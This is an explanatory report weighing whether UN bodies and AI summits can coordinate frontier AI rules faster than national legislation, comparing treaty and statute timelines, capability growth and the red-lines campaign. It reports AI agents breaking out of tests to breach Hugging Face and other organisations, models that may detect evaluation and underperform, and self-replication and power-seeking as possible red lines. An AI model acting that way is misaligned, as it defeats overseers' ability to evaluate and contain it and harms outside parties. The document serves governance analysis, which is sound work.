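# Can the United Nations and regular summits coordinate frontier AI regulation faster than national law can move?

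## The bodies, the kinds of rule and what "faster" means

Governments try to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, in two ways. National parliaments, regulators and the European Union write laws that companies must obey. Meanwhile, diplomats at the United Nations, and leaders at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, look for rules that many countries could share. Governments disagree about which approach should lead, and much of the disagreement is about time. Developers release stronger models every few months, while laws and treaties usually take years, a mismatch known as the pacing problem.

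"Frontier AI" has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rival ones, including the view that the term is just hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit use it for highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology does. A statute needs something a court can measure. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A fixed number is easier to apply than a relative definition, which leaves companies room to argue about whether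 it covers them, but the number goes out of date.

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls these two countries the "producer states".

### What each body can do

The General Assembly seats all 193 UN members and gives each one vote. Under the United Nations Charter, it may discuss almost anything and make recommendations to states. Questions of peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and most others need a simple majority. The Assembly also approves the UN's budget, divides the costs among members and creates subsidiary bodies. It used that last power to set up the Scientific Panel, 40 experts who assess evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance. But it cannot oblige a state to regulate an AI model. In November 2026 one of its committees passed a Russian draft resolution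 on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and sent it to the full Assembly for December, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). If the Assembly adopts the text, no member's legal duties will change, however it voted.

The Security Council, by contrast, can make decisions that every UN member has agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out. Under Chapter VII, it can find that something threatens international peace and then order measures against it, from cutting economic ties and communications to using military force. Such a decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it.

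"Chapter VII" is not an exact synonym for "binding", though lawyers often treat it as one. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013) points out that the Council can bind members without invoking Chapter VII, and that most Chapter VII resolutions also contain passages that bind nobody. In support of the first point, the research service of the German Bundestag quotes the argument that Article 25 would be superfluous if only enforcement measures were binding, because other articles already secure the effect of those measures.

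The Council can also act quickly. In September 2013, after the US and Russia had reached a deal on Syria's chemical weapons, the permanent members took nearly two weeks to turn it into a draft decision, which is faster than any parliament discussed here. For frontier AI, the Council would need both producer states to agree, and probably a finding that the technology threatens peace. Even then, its decision would bind states. The Council sometimes tries to bind individuals and other non-state actors too, but Security Council Report treats the future of that practice as open.

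A summit has no charter and no legislative power. It produces a declaration by governments and sometimes pledges by companies. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not mean to create obligations. But whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, not on its label. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty between Britain and China, and parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have become customary law, meaning rules that bind because states follow them as law.

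Parliaments and regulators can impose duties directly on companies. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents, protects whistleblowers, and lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The executive branch of a government can act faster. In June 2026 a US government directive told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. No international body has comparable powers. The directive also left people asking what evidence supported it and how it could be reviewed, which a slower procedure would normally have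 made clear.

The wording of UN texts reflects the difference in reach. Chesterman's (2026) review essay on global AI governance, *Architecture Without an Architect?*, compares two paragraphs of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. States commit themselves in one paragraph to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, but in the other they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

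### The life of a treaty

Only states, and international organisations with the power to make treaties, can conclude a treaty. Companies cannot be parties, which causes most of the delay between a treaty and its effect on a company's conduct. One example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, and has so far stalled at the fifth of seven stages.

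In the first stage, a body with authority gives someone a mandate to negotiate. Many proposals never get one. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards in September 2026, and 58 legislators from 36 countries have since signed a declaration urging the Assembly to open talks, according to Biometric Update. The convention will not have a mandate until the Assembly does so.

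Negotiation follows, and then adoption, which fixes the wording. A treaty conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless it chooses another rule. An international organisation usually adopts one by a resolution of its main representative body. Although the General Assembly's power is to recommend, it can also adopt the text of a treaty. It adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and each state then decided whether to join. The Council of Europe adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

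The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* opened for signature on 5 September 2024, when the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other states signed. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention listed 21 signatories. Signing subject to ratification does not bind a signatory to the treaty's terms, but it does oblige the signatory to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

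The convention has stalled at ratification, the formal consent to be bound. The European Parliament gave its approval by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. No one else on the Dutch list has ratified. Part of the delay is intended, because ratification is meant to give governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, adds that signing already earns a government a reputation for supporting the first AI treaty without forcing any immediate change in its own law.

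To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of a little over three months, according to a legal note on LexBlog. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. Long waits at this stage are not unusual. The 1969 Vienna Convention, which sets the rules for treaties, entered into force in 1980. Its sister convention of 1986 had still not done so when the UN issued its guide in 1999.

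The last kind of rule is domestic law. Article 3 of the AI convention, as reproduced by the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, applies the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it intends to do so. The EU has declared that it will use its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A developer in either place would therefore find its obligations in EU or Ukrainian law. Some constitutions let courts apply a ratified treaty directly, but a duty to address risks is hardly precise enough for a court to decide a case on. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect.

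States can skip some of these stages. They can agree that signature alone binds them, exchange diplomatic notes (a method sometimes chosen to avoid a vote in parliament), or apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. They can also sign a general framework treaty and add protocols with specific duties later. Frontier AI is not a routine matter, though, and governments mostly use the shortcuts that avoid ratification for routine agreements between two or a few states.

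### The life of a statute

A statute requires action by fewer bodies. Someone publishes a bill, committees amend it, the legislature votes, and in many systems a president or governor signs or vetoes it. The law takes effect on a date set in its text, though some duties may start later and regulators may need more time to write the details. After that, a regulator or prosecutor can bring a case.

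California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect about three months later, on 1 January 2026. It did not need any other government's consent, and it applied to developers without a second law to implement it.

### Three meanings of "faster"

One can ask whether international bodies can move faster than national law and mean any of three things.

In its plainest sense, "faster" means that the UN or the summits produce binding rules sooner than parliaments do. Dates can settle this if we count the same event for both. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, note that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention were finished almost simultaneously in the summer of 2024. That looks like a tie if we count when the texts were finished, but the AI Act was clearly faster if we count when they took legal force, because the convention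 is still not in force.

"Faster" can also mean aligning national laws before they diverge. Countries are already drafting AI laws, and an international text could give drafters a common definition, test or incident report form. The text need not be binding, but it has to arrive while the laws are still being drafted. Alignment could help because a system built in one country, hosted in another and used worldwide now faces different rules in different countries, and it is unsettled whether one country would accept another's safety evaluation. Similar laws would be weak evidence that the international text had worked, since legislators also copy each other.

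The last meaning is acceleration, where a summit or treaty leads a government to legislate earlier than it would have alone. This is the hardest to prove because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The EU's ratification of the convention is a poor example, because the EU will carry out the convention through an act it had adopted almost two years before ratifying. The treaty therefore brought none of that act's duties forward.

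An organisation can move much more slowly than national lawmakers and still help align national rules. Much of the argument between the UN's supporters and its critics arises because one side is talking about alignment and the other about speed.

### The clock

Comparing the speed of a treaty with that of a statute requires timing both the same way. The timing starts with the formal mandate to negotiate or the first published proposal, and it can stop at any of four points.

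| Stopping point | Treaty | Statute or EU regulation | Assembly resolution or summit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | States adopt the wording | The legislature passes it, with the executive's signature where the system requires one | States adopt or endorse the wording |
| Legal force | Enough states ratify and any waiting period ends | The law enters into force | Not reached |
| First duty applies | A company must comply with a national law that carries out the treaty | A company must comply with the law itself | Not reached, though companies may act voluntarily |
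| First enforcement | An authority acts under that national law | An authority acts under the law itself | Not reached |

A non-binding text nearly always looks fast because its timing ends at the first row. That is a fair measure when the question is alignment, but it is misleading when the question is whether international coordination moves faster than national law, because it compares an announcement with enacted legislation.

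Counting only finished texts is also misleading. California's SB 53 looks quick only if its predecessor is left out. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the governor vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill from the 2024 session, and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. The much narrower SB 53 followed, so the sponsors got less than they first wanted. International failures are easier to overlook because talks can continue without a veto to mark the failure. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the UN's conventional weapons convention in 2014, and an expert group has met every year since 2017. Chesterman describes the progress as halting at best, but a list of adopted treaties would leave out all those years. It is better to include unfinished attempts and treat their length so far as a minimum.

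### Where EU law belongs

EU law has features of both international and national law. States created the Union by treaty, and their ministers adopt its laws together with an elected parliament, so the AI Act comes from an international body. But its effect resembles that of a national statute, because it binds companies across the member states without separate ratification in each. The Union also signs treaties alongside states, as it did with the AI convention.

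This report puts EU law on the national side of the comparison, but lists it separately because counting it as international would give that side its fastest binding rule. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the Union adopted it three years later, more than a year before California became the first US state to regulate frontier developers directly. A supporter of the UN could fairly cite the Act as proof that an international body can write binding AI rules. But those three years exclude the decades that EU members spent, from the Treaty of Rome of 1957 onwards, ratifying treaties that let common institutions legislate for them. UN members have given the General Assembly no such power, and a summit has no standing institutions that could hold it.

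## Whether regulation lags behind frontier AI

Whether treaties or statutes move faster matters mainly if both lag behind frontier AI, and most writers on AI governance assume that they do. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this lag, known as the pacing problem, structural, and credits the idea to Marchant and colleagues (2011) and Moses (2007). "Structural" implies that the delay comes from the normal procedures of legislatures and courts, such as hearings, votes and appeals, so politicians cannot remove it just by trying harder.

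Lawmakers cannot solve the problem just by starting earlier. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes David Collingridge's observation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, he wrote, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Lawmakers who act early can choose almost any rule but have to guess at the harm. If they wait, they know more, but companies have already built products that users depend on.

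Chesterman gives examples of regulating too early and too late. US research on stem cells fell behind after lobbyists won a moratorium in 2001, while governments left social media alone for two decades and are still struggling with the harms. A body that legislates quickly may therefore only replace the second mistake with the first. Collingridge, who did not think the dilemma hopeless, favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in.

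When law is slow to change, it can hold a technology back rather than leave it unregulated. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended, so legislators have to amend both kinds of law before autonomous ships and cars can operate.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a version of Collingridge's problem called the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change faster than researchers can collect evidence about their effects. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The Bletchley summit commissioned the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It makes no policy recommendations but describes some measures that require less foresight. For instance, incident reports supply part of the missing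 evidence, and developers who layer several safeguards do not need any one of them to work every time.

Developers have already had to act on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks that year, setting out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Companies can use these frameworks to decide in advance how they will respond to a dangerous capability, but this only works if tests can detect it.

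### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report

The UN's Scientific Panel has serious doubts about those tests. Its members, appointed in February 2026, wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about a month and a half, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch briefing on 1 July. The report reviews published research, benchmark scores and company documents, with figures up to May. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because people from very different backgrounds had to agree on the text. According to the Panel's disclaimer, however, members broadly agree with the report but don't have to endorse every point.

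The Panel's most relevant finding on the pacing problem is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Most of its support for this concerns measurement. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which can then no longer be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models may detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability. Agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision, are even harder to assess, especially when several interact.

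A law can forbid the release of a model with a dangerous capability, but it will not do much if neither the company nor the regulator can detect that capability. Passing the law sooner would not help them detect it.

The Panel has less evidence on governance itself. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found them fragmented, with few attempts to measure their real-world effects. It says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how well they work. The Panel can therefore show that capabilities have risen quickly and that the tests are poor, but not how badly existing rules have failed. It also says that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them, which suggests that missing laws are not the main problem. Staffing may be a bigger one. According to the Panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff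 to follow rapid change and adapt their rules to it.

The Panel's mandate limits it to non-military AI and bars it from prescribing policy. At the launch, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to check models before release, and both co-chairs answered that recommendations were not their role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News' *‘The science is here’* reported, but that is his conclusion, not a finding of the Panel. Gaps in the science also limit what the Panel can conclude. For example, it writes that researchers still poorly understand how far AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics. Its first full report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

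The Panel and Bengio and colleagues are also not independent sources. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the earlier report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites that report for its account of the evidence dilemma. When the earlier report came out, he was already describing a gap between the pace of technology and the ability to put safeguards in place, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

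### How far models move while lawmakers draft

According to the United Nations report, the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete on their own has doubled every four to seven months. The figure comes from METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. One of the Panel's charts puts the doubling time at 6.6 months over the long run and 4.6 months since October 2024.

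If task length keeps doubling every *d* months and lawmakers take *t* months to draft a rule, task length grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/*d* in that time.

| Time to make the rule | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 doublings, about 23 times | 2.6 doublings, about 6 times |
| 40 months | 10 doublings, about 1,000 times | 5.7 doublings, about 52 times |

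The EU took about 40 months to bring its AI Act from proposal to legal force. Models that could manage one-hour tasks at the start of such a period would manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by the end if task length doubled every four months. If it doubled every seven months, they would reach about 52 hours, a little over a working week. This three-month difference in doubling time changes the result almost twentyfold, so quoting only the larger number leaves out most of the uncertainty.

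METR usually measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but that success rate would be too low for most jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Even at this higher standard, task length has at least tripled in a year, which means doubling about every seven and a half months.

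METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). A one-hour time horizon that grows 23-fold already exceeds that limit, so the larger figures in the table are extrapolations that METR could not check with those tasks.

A thousandfold increase in task length does not mean that a model is a thousand times better, either. Like task length, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one score, shows progress speeding up in 2024, but it does not produce an alarming multiple. It has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which would come to about 51 points over 40 months.

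The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a partial guide to its risk, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well people have defended the likely targets. The Panel's discussion of cybersecurity illustrates this. Firefox's developers fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they brought in advanced AI models. Attackers could have used the same capability to find and exploit those bugs. Models that can complete longer tasks therefore made both attack and defence easier, and Bengio and colleagues are uncertain which side will gain more.

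The arithmetic supports a more modest claim, that a rule based on what models can do today will apply to quite different models by the time it takes effect. How much this matters depends on the rule. A list of dangerous capabilities may need constant revision, while a duty to publish test results could stay useful for years, provided the tests are updated as models change.

### Rules that age before they apply

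The EU's AI Act began to go out of date while lawmakers were still negotiating it. The Commission's original proposal mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, and attached duties to the riskier uses. This approach works poorly for general-purpose models, which have no single use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, and reached 100 million users in two months. Governments had already started to discuss general-purpose systems, but negotiators finalized the duties for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT's release.

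The law did fail to keep up, but the slow procedure also helped. If the EU had finished the Act in early 2022, it would have had to reopen it almost immediately to add those duties.

A rule that defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them can become less accurate as the technology changes. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. Large training runs have been a fair sign of a powerful model. But since early 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from letting models use more computing power to work out an answer. A training threshold does not count the computing power spent on answers, so a model below it may come to match one above it. As chips get cheaper,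 models that are no longer near the frontier will also cross the threshold.

The AI Act lets the Commission change its training-compute threshold without a new statute, so the Commission can correct a threshold that is too low or too high. This power helps less if training compute stops being a good indicator of what a model can do.

AI agents may cause the next mismatch between regulation and technology. The Panel warns that institutions designed for static models supervised by a person do not fit systems that act in the world and can cause harm with no identifiable human in the loop. It wants regulators to be able to measure human oversight, and adds that putting a reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically improve the outcome.

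### Agents that broke out of their tests

Events soon after the Panel's launch gave this warning more weight. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

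These incidents are strong evidence that developers' ability to contain and monitor agents lags behind what the agents can do. The companies were testing for dangerous skills, and the tests led to break-ins. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Still, none of the incidents met Bengio and colleagues' definition of "loss of control", which requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control.

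The incidents are weaker evidence on whether legislation is late. Breaking into computers was already a crime in many countries. A new law might have required an outside check on how the companies isolated their agents, which might have caught a configuration error. But no legislature could have required companies to use a reliable containment method, because engineers did not have one.

### Why the lag may be smaller than it looks

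In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that the law doesn't need to catch up with AI. Tort law (which lets injured people sue), contract law and criminal law, in his view, already cover most of what AI can do wrong, including fraud committed with a chatbot. He says judges can apply these general rules case by case, once they know the facts, so nobody has to predict the technology. From the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT, he sees people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then call for special laws that are rarely needed.

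Chesterman accepts part of this. He writes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, and that governments can deal with bias and unsafe products by making sure human rights and product liability law apply. But he also wants red lines against AI that people could not control or contain, and rules that keep an AI system's actions attributable to a person, company or state.

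General law works well for familiar harms with an identifiable victim and culprit, such as defamation or a faulty product. But it mostly takes effect after the damage is done, and compensation cannot repair a catastrophe. It is also hard to apply when responsibility is unclear. Many computer-crime laws require proof that someone intended to gain access without permission, and a developer whose agent escapes from a test may have had no such intent. The Panel considers it unsettled how liability law will adapt to models that change weekly.

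Dickinson also warns that hasty laws can do lasting damage. They may lock in early designs and favour the large companies best able to influence the drafting. Agencies may then leave outdated rules in place because the procedure for changing them is too burdensome. Early drafting can also overreach. Chesterman notes that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law from the 1980s, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse if read literally. Dickinson's point about procedure partly confirms the pacing problem, because an agency that cannot update its rules will fall behind. His remedy is to write fewer rules and keep them general. A wrong rule in a treaty could be even harder to undo, since many governments might have to agree to the correction.

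Whether a rule lags also depends on how fast AI progresses, which is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A rule that takes 40 months to complete, begun in October 2026, would be ready in February 2030, so its drafters would be implicitly assuming one of these outcomes. If progress levels off soon, the rule would apply to models much like those its drafters had studied. If AI speeds up its own development, 18 months could be too long, and an international body that finished in half that time might also be late.

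## The case for the United Nations

Supporters of the United Nations argue that it should lead in coordinating the rules for frontier AI because only the UN seats every government, so no other body could act with every country's consent. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General until the end of 2026, makes this argument most often. The Chinese government, many developing countries and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, make versions of it too. They reason that AI's harms cross borders and that companies can move away from strict laws. They also argue that a few rich states have written most of the existing rules, which the rest of the world never agreed to.

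### Harms that cross borders

In HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that a few countries develop the most capable models, but the risks can spread anywhere. Many of the exposed countries are poorly prepared. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

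Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), "Not one country can actually deal with this technology on its own," and named the UN as the body that could. Her co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, was more cautious, saying that governments lacked the right tools nationally and internationally, and that policymakers had to understand the systems before they could act effectively.

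Cross-border harm shows that countries depend on one another, but that doesn't mean all of them have to agree. If the United States and China regulated their own developers well, other countries would be safer without signing anything. But those countries would have to trust two foreign governments to protect them, and this would work only while frontier models remain concentrated in the United States and China.

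A country can also set conditions for selling AI in its market. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when an interviewer asked whether a frontier lab should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should be able to cut off the lab's models in an emergency. Barbados could put both rules into law. But a company could leave such a small market and lose little, so these conditions would carry more weight if many countries set them together.

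### Companies that could move

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing to operate where the law is weakest. Chesterman expects AI companies to do this to the extent that borders constrain them at all. Suppose one country requires six months of testing before release and another requires none. A developer that moves to the second can release six months sooner, and governments that fear losing developers may weaken their own rules. Guterres warned of such a "race to the bottom" before the General Assembly met in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A common minimum standard would remove the advantage of moving only if it applied everywhere a developer might go, so this argument favours a universal body.

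Frontier developers may be less mobile than the argument assumes. They need enormous amounts of computing power, which Chesterman describes as concentrated in a few firms and jurisdictions, and the US has used export controls to restrict access to advanced chips. A developer that left for a lax jurisdiction could lose access to those chips. Some laws would also still apply to it, such as the EU's AI Act, which covers foreign companies that place models on the EU market. Supporters of the UN mostly argue from companies' incentives, not from cases of frontier developers that have moved. Still, a credible threat to leave may be enough to weaken a bill.

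Stopping regulatory arbitrage would take a treaty that every likely host country ratified and enforced. A government could endorse a non-binding UN text and then pass no law, and the governments keenest to attract developers would have the most reason to do that. The arbitrage argument therefore supports binding global rules much better than it supports the looser coordination that the UN currently proposes.

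### Rules that most countries did not write

The best-known evidence on representation comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's AI Advisory Body, which Guterres convened to recommend how the world should govern AI. The body examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. Those 118 are about 61% of the UN's 193 members. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, identifies the seven countries as the members of the G7, a group of wealthy industrialised democracies.

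A footnote explains that the advisory body's sample for these figures excludes two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. All 193 UNESCO members adopted that recommendation, so if it were included, nearly every country would be party to at least one initiative. The count therefore shows that few countries belong to the initiatives led by rich states, not that few have taken part in AI governance. It still helps the UN's case, because the texts that reached nearly every country came from UN bodies.

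According to Noroeste, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any AI discussion. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the UNESCO recommendation. He also told the meeting that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, in remarks the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, but Donmez (2026) reports that representatives of 170 countries came.

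Governments that had little part in writing the rules have complained about it. Mottley said small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and a co-chair of the Dialogue, told Kawamori that some countries have strong infrastructure and research while others still struggle with internet connections. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warns that developing countries' limited influence could cause global AI governance to fail. That is plausible because a government has less reason to enforce a rule that others wrote for their own companies and courts.

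Fuller representation may also shift attention away from frontier safety. In the consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to IT-Online, while most other groups put safety first. A country without a large data centre has good reason to care more about access to AI than about limits on models it cannot build, so a forum of such countries may spend most of its time on sharing the technology's benefits. But capacity-building and safety overlap. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the Scientific Panel, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Countries where those languages are spoken need the capacity to test models themselves.

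Chesterman's main objection is that an equal seat at the UN gives a government a say over the text of an agreement but not over the companies that decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Agreement among countries without frontier developers does not restrain those companies.

### Why the UN and not another body

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, written for the Center for AI and Digital Policy (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), describes the UN as a leading force in AI governance based on human rights. They write that UNESCO's recommendation was the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics, and that the advisory body's report helped bring about the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. The Center has a stake in this record because it had proposed an international panel to the advisory body. These examples show that the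 UN can agree on principles and set up institutions, but not that it can change what developers do.

China argues for a UN role on grounds of equality between countries, but that role would also serve its own interests. President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and Guterres praised it in Shanghai in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026). The initiative supports talks within the UN framework on an international AI institution and a stronger voice for developing countries. It opposes unilateral coercive measures and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. China is outside the G7 and subject to US chip controls, so it would benefit from a forum where it has the same vote as the United States and developing countries form the majority. The General Assembly's recommendations also would not bind Chinese developers. These interests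 don't make the argument about equality wrong, but they suggest that China would be more willing to support a UN forum than to accept UN inspections.

In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Neither China nor the United States was among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). China's absence is weak evidence about its motives, since China may have objected to the sponsors or the wording, and it has promoted an AI organisation of its own.

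Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, reject a central body altogether, calling attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and the present mix of decentralised efforts beneficial. Their criticism applies best to proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The advisory body asked for much less, a small UN office to act as "glue" between existing initiatives.

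Guterres acknowledged in Barbados that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for that, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). He wants to reform these institutions and insists that the UN has the legitimacy to lead.

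### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most ambitious recent demand for international AI rules came from outside the UN. On 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual session, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026 and to make them operational "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

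Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* (2025) reported that more than 200 people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state. The campaign now claims more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organisations. The signatories include Bengio, Ressa, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton and several senior Chinese scientists, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, also signed. Both evidently thought domestic law and an international agreement could work together.

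The call left the red lines for scientists and diplomats to define, though its website gives examples, such as forbidding AI systems to make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. This made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest work. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay in support of the campaign, separates bans on what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance, from bans on what a system itself does, such as self-replication. Under a ban on self-replication, the developer has to show before release that the system will not replicate itself.

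The essay acknowledges that this would be difficult. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so a regulator could define it fairly clearly. "Power-seeking" is much vaguer, because a system that acquires more computing power may only be trying to finish a harmless task. The essay says that even with a precise definition, developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross the red lines. It argues that regulators should demand proof anyway, as they do with nuclear plants. If governments enforced that standard strictly, they could stop the release of most frontier models, which makes it harder to see red lines as the "lowest common denominator" that the campaign describes.

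Nothing appears to have met the deadline as of late November 2026. The Finnish and Norwegian call came closest in subject, but it is non-binding and sets no thresholds. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking for agreed red lines in September. Some of the campaign's examples have official support. The United States and China have agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and UNESCO's recommendation opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. But the agreement and the recommendation both predate the campaign, and neither has the enforcement it asked for.

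### Guterres's one-year call

On 23 November 2026, five weeks before that deadline, Guterres asked UN members to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He was speaking at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, and wanted independent and credible oversight to support the framework. When he spoke to reporters at the close, he asked states only to "begin discussions".

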